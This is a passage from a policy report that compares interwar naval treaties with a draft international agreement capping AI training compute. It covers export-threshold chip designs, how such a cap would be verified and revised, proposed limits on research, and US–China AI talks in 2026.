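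An eightfold lead would add only modestly to capability, which rises with the logarithm of compute. On Ho and colleagues' scale, it amounts to about 0.35 units, less than two-thirds of the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The lead would also narrow as each side learned the other's methods through published papers, researchers changing jobs, and espionage, which the formula leaves out. A per-run cap would therefore give each side a strong reason to keep its methods secret, as Japan did with its Type 93 torpedo.

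### Chips built to American export limits

The closest real example in AI of building to a limit involves chips. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The main rule applied to chips that reached both a threshold for processing performance and a threshold of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips.

Nvidia's A100 reached both thresholds in the US export controls, one for computing speed and one for how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which could calculate just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It then made the H800, a version of the newer H100 with a similar restriction. Slower connections make it harder to use thousands of chips on one training run, but engineers can partly work around them. DeepSeek trained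 its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

In October 2023 the department dropped the test of connection speed, which brought the A800 and H800 under the licence requirement. The new rule was based on processing performance and performance per unit of chip area, so that companies could not avoid it by selling smaller chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368 on the official measure of performance, just under a threshold of 2,400. The H100 scores 15,824, according to the definitions in Scher and colleagues' draft.

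The H20 was better than its score suggested because its memory was larger and faster than the original H100's. The rule did not limit memory size or speed. How fast a chip runs a model often depends more on how fast it can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate, so the H20 was strong for inference but weak for training. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 as well, and in July the government said it would grant licences.

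As with treaty cruisers, the limit on these chips became the design target, and designers put their effort into features it did not count. Like the 1922 cruiser rules, it also applied to each chip and set no total, so a Chinese company could make up for weaker chips by buying more.

The main difference is that the United States imposed the limit on sales to a rival without any agreement, and accepted no limit on its own chips. Nvidia built up to the threshold to keep its customers, whereas navies did so to match each other's ships. The American government could also change the rule by itself and took a year to deal with the A800, while the naval powers needed eight years and two more conferences to add total limits on cruisers. But China had made no promise, so it was free to develop more powerful chips of its own, which a country that had signed a hardware cap could not lawfully do.

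## How a compute cap could be defined, checked and revised

Besides setting limits, the naval treaties defined a ton, listed what governments had to tell each other, and provided for changes. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has clauses for the same purposes and adds inspections, which the naval treaties lacked.

| Clause | Naval treaties | Draft AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Tons of standard displacement | Operations (FLOP) in a training run |
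| Main exclusion | Fuel and reserve boiler water | Running a trained model |
| Declarations | From 1930, within a month of laying a keel and within a month of completion | Before each run above 10²² FLOP, plus a list of large chip clusters every 90 days |
| Inspection | None | Inspectors in data centres and short-notice visits to suspected sites |
| Review | Conference eight years after the 1922 treaty took effect | Conference every three years, with changes to thresholds in between |
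| Answer to outsiders' building | From 1930, the parties could build more themselves | Export controls and sanctions, with force as a last resort |
| Leaving | Two years' notice under the 1922 treaty | Twelve months' notice, and the country must give up or disable its large chip clusters |

### What counts as training

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before training it. They chose to limit compute instead because it is fairly easy to define and measure. The naval powers limited tonnage and gun calibre for similar reasons, although neither fully measured a ship's fighting power.

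Any such measure leaves something out, and the choice helps some countries more than others. The exclusion of fuel let the United States build long-range cruisers without giving up guns or armour. The draft excludes inference. It defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's parameters, which has these effects:

| Computation | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Main first stage of training | Counts, with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP |
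| Later training of the same model | Counts as a separate run, with a limit of 10²³ FLOP |
| Large searches for the best training settings | Count if they adjust parameters |
| Discarded runs | Each must stay within the limit, but they do not add to the final model's total |
| Using one model to write training data for another | Does not count, though inspectors can see the data for runs above 10²² FLOP |
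| Answering users | Does not count |

Excluding inference from the cap favours whoever owns the most chips. Model-generated training data is the hardest case. A developer could use more computation to have one model write examples than to train another on them, and only the training would count. To count both, inspectors would have to monitor inference and separate text written for training from ordinary answers. Scher and colleagues consider controls on inference more invasive than controls on training, which is one reason they want an agreement before models become dangerous to run.

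Discarded runs matter because developers usually try many versions of a method before the final run. A limit on each run does not restrict the total compute they use on these trials. A yearly limit on all training would restrict it, much as a total tonnage limit restricted a whole fleet. The draft also does not specify whether several rounds of later training on one model are counted together. The 1930 treaty had a similar gap, since navies did not have to report a ship's new weight after a refit.

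The draft counts memory as well as processing performance, unlike the American export rules that left the H20's memory uncounted. It requires countries to declare any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s on either measure. A group of 106 H20s would fall below the performance threshold, but 16 would be enough to exceed the memory threshold because each H20 has more memory than an H100.

### Checking ships and checking chips

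A cruiser took years to build, and a foreign naval attaché could see it from the shore. Even so, nobody proved at the time that Japan's heavy cruisers were about an eighth heavier than the treaty allowed. AI training is harder to observe, because a training run looks much like any other data centre work from outside, and the finished model is a file that people can copy.

The hardware is easier to track because it uses a lot of power and comes from a few suppliers. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts continuously. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the advanced processors in AI chips, and three firms make the fast memory. By contrast, each naval power had its own shipyards.

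In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well this kind of control would work. They think inspectors could keep declared data centres within the rules, because the operator could cut the power if doubts remained. They also think governments could track new chips from the factory to a declared site, or halt production where they could not track them.

The weakest part of checking a cap is finding existing chips that nobody has declared. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of them, although it looked only for large sites. Satellites can reliably pick out data centres of about 10,000 H100s or more, but smaller ones are much harder to distinguish from other buildings. The 10,000 threshold comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies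 may do better.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Four set limits: Scher and colleagues' draft, Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The other four focus on verification and leave the limit open. They are the proposals by Wasil and colleagues, by Harack and colleagues, and by Scher and Thiergart, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND.

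| Proposal | Bans runs above | Inspectors on site | Register of chip locations | Tracking of new chips | Satellites | Whistleblower protection | Checks built into chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
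| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wasil and colleagues | Not set | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harack and colleagues | Not set | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baker and colleagues | Not set | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scher and Thiergart | Not set | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Inspectors and a register of chip locations each appear in seven of the eight proposals. The proposals by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues include no measures for finding hidden data centres. Only the draft agreement would move chips into a limited number of monitored buildings.

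A looser cap is easier to check. Miotti et al. and Aguirre also propose maximum computing speeds of 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations a second, equal to roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, and satellites can find facilities of that size. At 10¹⁹ operations a second, a run would take more than three years to reach 10²⁷ operations, so the speed limit would matter more than the limit on the run. But both proposals would also license much smaller facilities, and the draft would require declarations of anything above 16 H100s. At that scale, governments would have to depend on sales records, inspections and informants.

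Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check large projects, meaning those that use thousands of chips for months:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Baker and colleagues think that each of these methods, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. The three that rely on people could start soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. The technical ones are not ready, because engineers still need to produce thoroughly vetted security designs for chips, recording devices and sensors that rival countries can trust, and secure computers to analyse the results. They also warn that monitoring could expose trade secrets or concentrate power, and suggest requiring several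 parties to approve any enforcement.

Scher and colleagues expect secure remote monitoring to take two to five years to develop, so their draft agreement relies at first on people in the data centres. It also allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the agreement's Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The other would still have its own intelligence and could treat the refusal as a sign of guilt.

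Governments would still have to decide how to respond to a proven violation, as Britain did when it learned the *Gorizia*'s true weight. Koopmanschap and Barten leave this question out of their study. The draft lists sanctions first, then sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. This gives governments more options than they had under the naval treaties, where the strongest response was to abandon the agreement. But the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so neither could easily convince the other that it would bomb a data centre over an illegal training run.

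### Changing the limits

The 1922 treaty provided for a conference on technical developments eight years after it took effect, which would have been 1931. Competition in cruisers moved faster, and the powers met in 1927 and 1930 instead. An eight-year wait would be far too long for AI. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, it would fall about 6,600-fold in eight years, and 27-fold even in the three years between the draft's review conferences.

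The draft therefore lets its technical body change thresholds between conferences. In an emergency, the head of that body can change them immediately for 30 days, and the Executive Council must approve any extension. The technical body can also test models trained within the limits, which would give it direct evidence of how much a given amount of compute can achieve.

The escalator clause of 1930 let the parties raise their limits in response to an outsider's warship building. The draft has no such clause, and its parties would instead try to stop an outsider's project while keeping their own limits in place. This makes sense if a single dangerous model anywhere threatens everyone, as Scher and colleagues believe. A government that doubts this would find the draft harder to accept, because it would be giving up its right to match a rival.

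Requiring consensus protects the thresholds from pressure to relax them, as Scher and colleagues say, but it also makes them hard to tighten. If the United States and China disagree about an emergency reduction, the old threshold returns after 30 days. As methods improve, the same threshold allows more capable models each year, so a deadlock favours the side that wants a looser cap.

Lower thresholds would also be harder to enforce. At the same threefold rate, in about six years it would take only 16 H100s to do work that takes 10,000 today. Scher and colleagues write that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter. They think monitoring those computers would be wrong even if it were possible, so they propose slowing the improvement itself.

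### Limits on research

The naval treaties limited a ship's size and guns but did not restrict research. A navy could weld its hulls, improve its engines or develop an oxygen torpedo without breaking any rule. Article VIII of the draft would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, better methods of making AI chips, and faster or more efficient chip designs. A research division would prohibit some of this work and monitor the rest. Parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research for particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

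Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they support it mainly because AI improves through both more compute and better methods, so a limit on only one would let AI keep improving through the other. Steady progress in methods would at least give some warning. They worry more about sudden advances, such as the transformer, which by one estimate was worth about two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that a cap would barely affect it.

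The argument is weaker if most efficiency gains need growing compute, as experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest. The ban would then matter mainly for rare inventions that work at a small scale, which are the hardest to prevent.

Enforcement would start with the technical staff who develop AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. Governments could interview them, follow where they work and place auditors in some organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could develop a new kind of AI unnoticed.

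The boundary would also cause disputes. The draft restricts methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the compute required, and leaves officials to decide what those words mean. A better method for a medical model may also improve a general one. The factories that make AI chips also make phone chips, so a ban on better manufacturing could slow progress in products unrelated to AI.

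There are also legal and political problems. The closest US precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it, and the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. Governments could misuse the power to track researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that an uncontrolled race could leave a handful of people in charge of superintelligent AI, which would be a greater danger to freedom.

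Even a successful ban could shift the competition again. If Huntington was right that limits on quality push rivals to compete in numbers, the two sides would compete by adding chips and running more inference.

### Published comparisons with the naval treaties

Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 treaty as a precedent for setting a cap below existing levels. They also cite it for their rule on declaring chips, because the naval powers listed their capital ships and gave notice when replacing them. They say that a precedent shows a measure is politically possible, not that it will work. They do not discuss the treaty cruisers or the false declarations, and most of their other examples come from nuclear and chemical weapons agreements.

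*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) also uses nuclear arms control as its model, since it gives the longest record of hostile superpowers learning to check on each other. In one case, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable test can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. This is a serious objection to limits on what models can do, but less serious for a compute cap, because inspectors would only have to count chips and operations.

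In a 2023 article, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison described three differences between nuclear weapons and AI: private companies lead AI development, AI is digital and does not need the same physical infrastructure, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. The second point is weaker for the largest models, which need enormous data centres.

Neither work compares inference with a warship's fuel, later training with a refit, or changes in compute thresholds with the naval conferences. Those parallels are this report's interpretation of the naval treaties and the draft agreement.

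### US–China talks in late 2026

No government has agreed to a compute cap. In September 2026, after prominent people in technology and politics had spent weeks calling for stricter AI regulation, Washington and Beijing announced regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The Americans call the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese call them the AI Dialogue.

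On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

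The incident channel resembles the hotlines between the two governments that Scher and colleagues recommend as an early measure. Limits on training would be a much larger step, which Trump has ruled out. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at a summit in Shenzhen on the day he met Xi, Trump said the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain AI. Xi called for the two countries to work together on security risks and keep AI under human control.

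Chips remain a source of conflict. Washington had tightened its export restrictions days before the meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The draft agreement would require the two governments to show each other where their chips are and how they are using them. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
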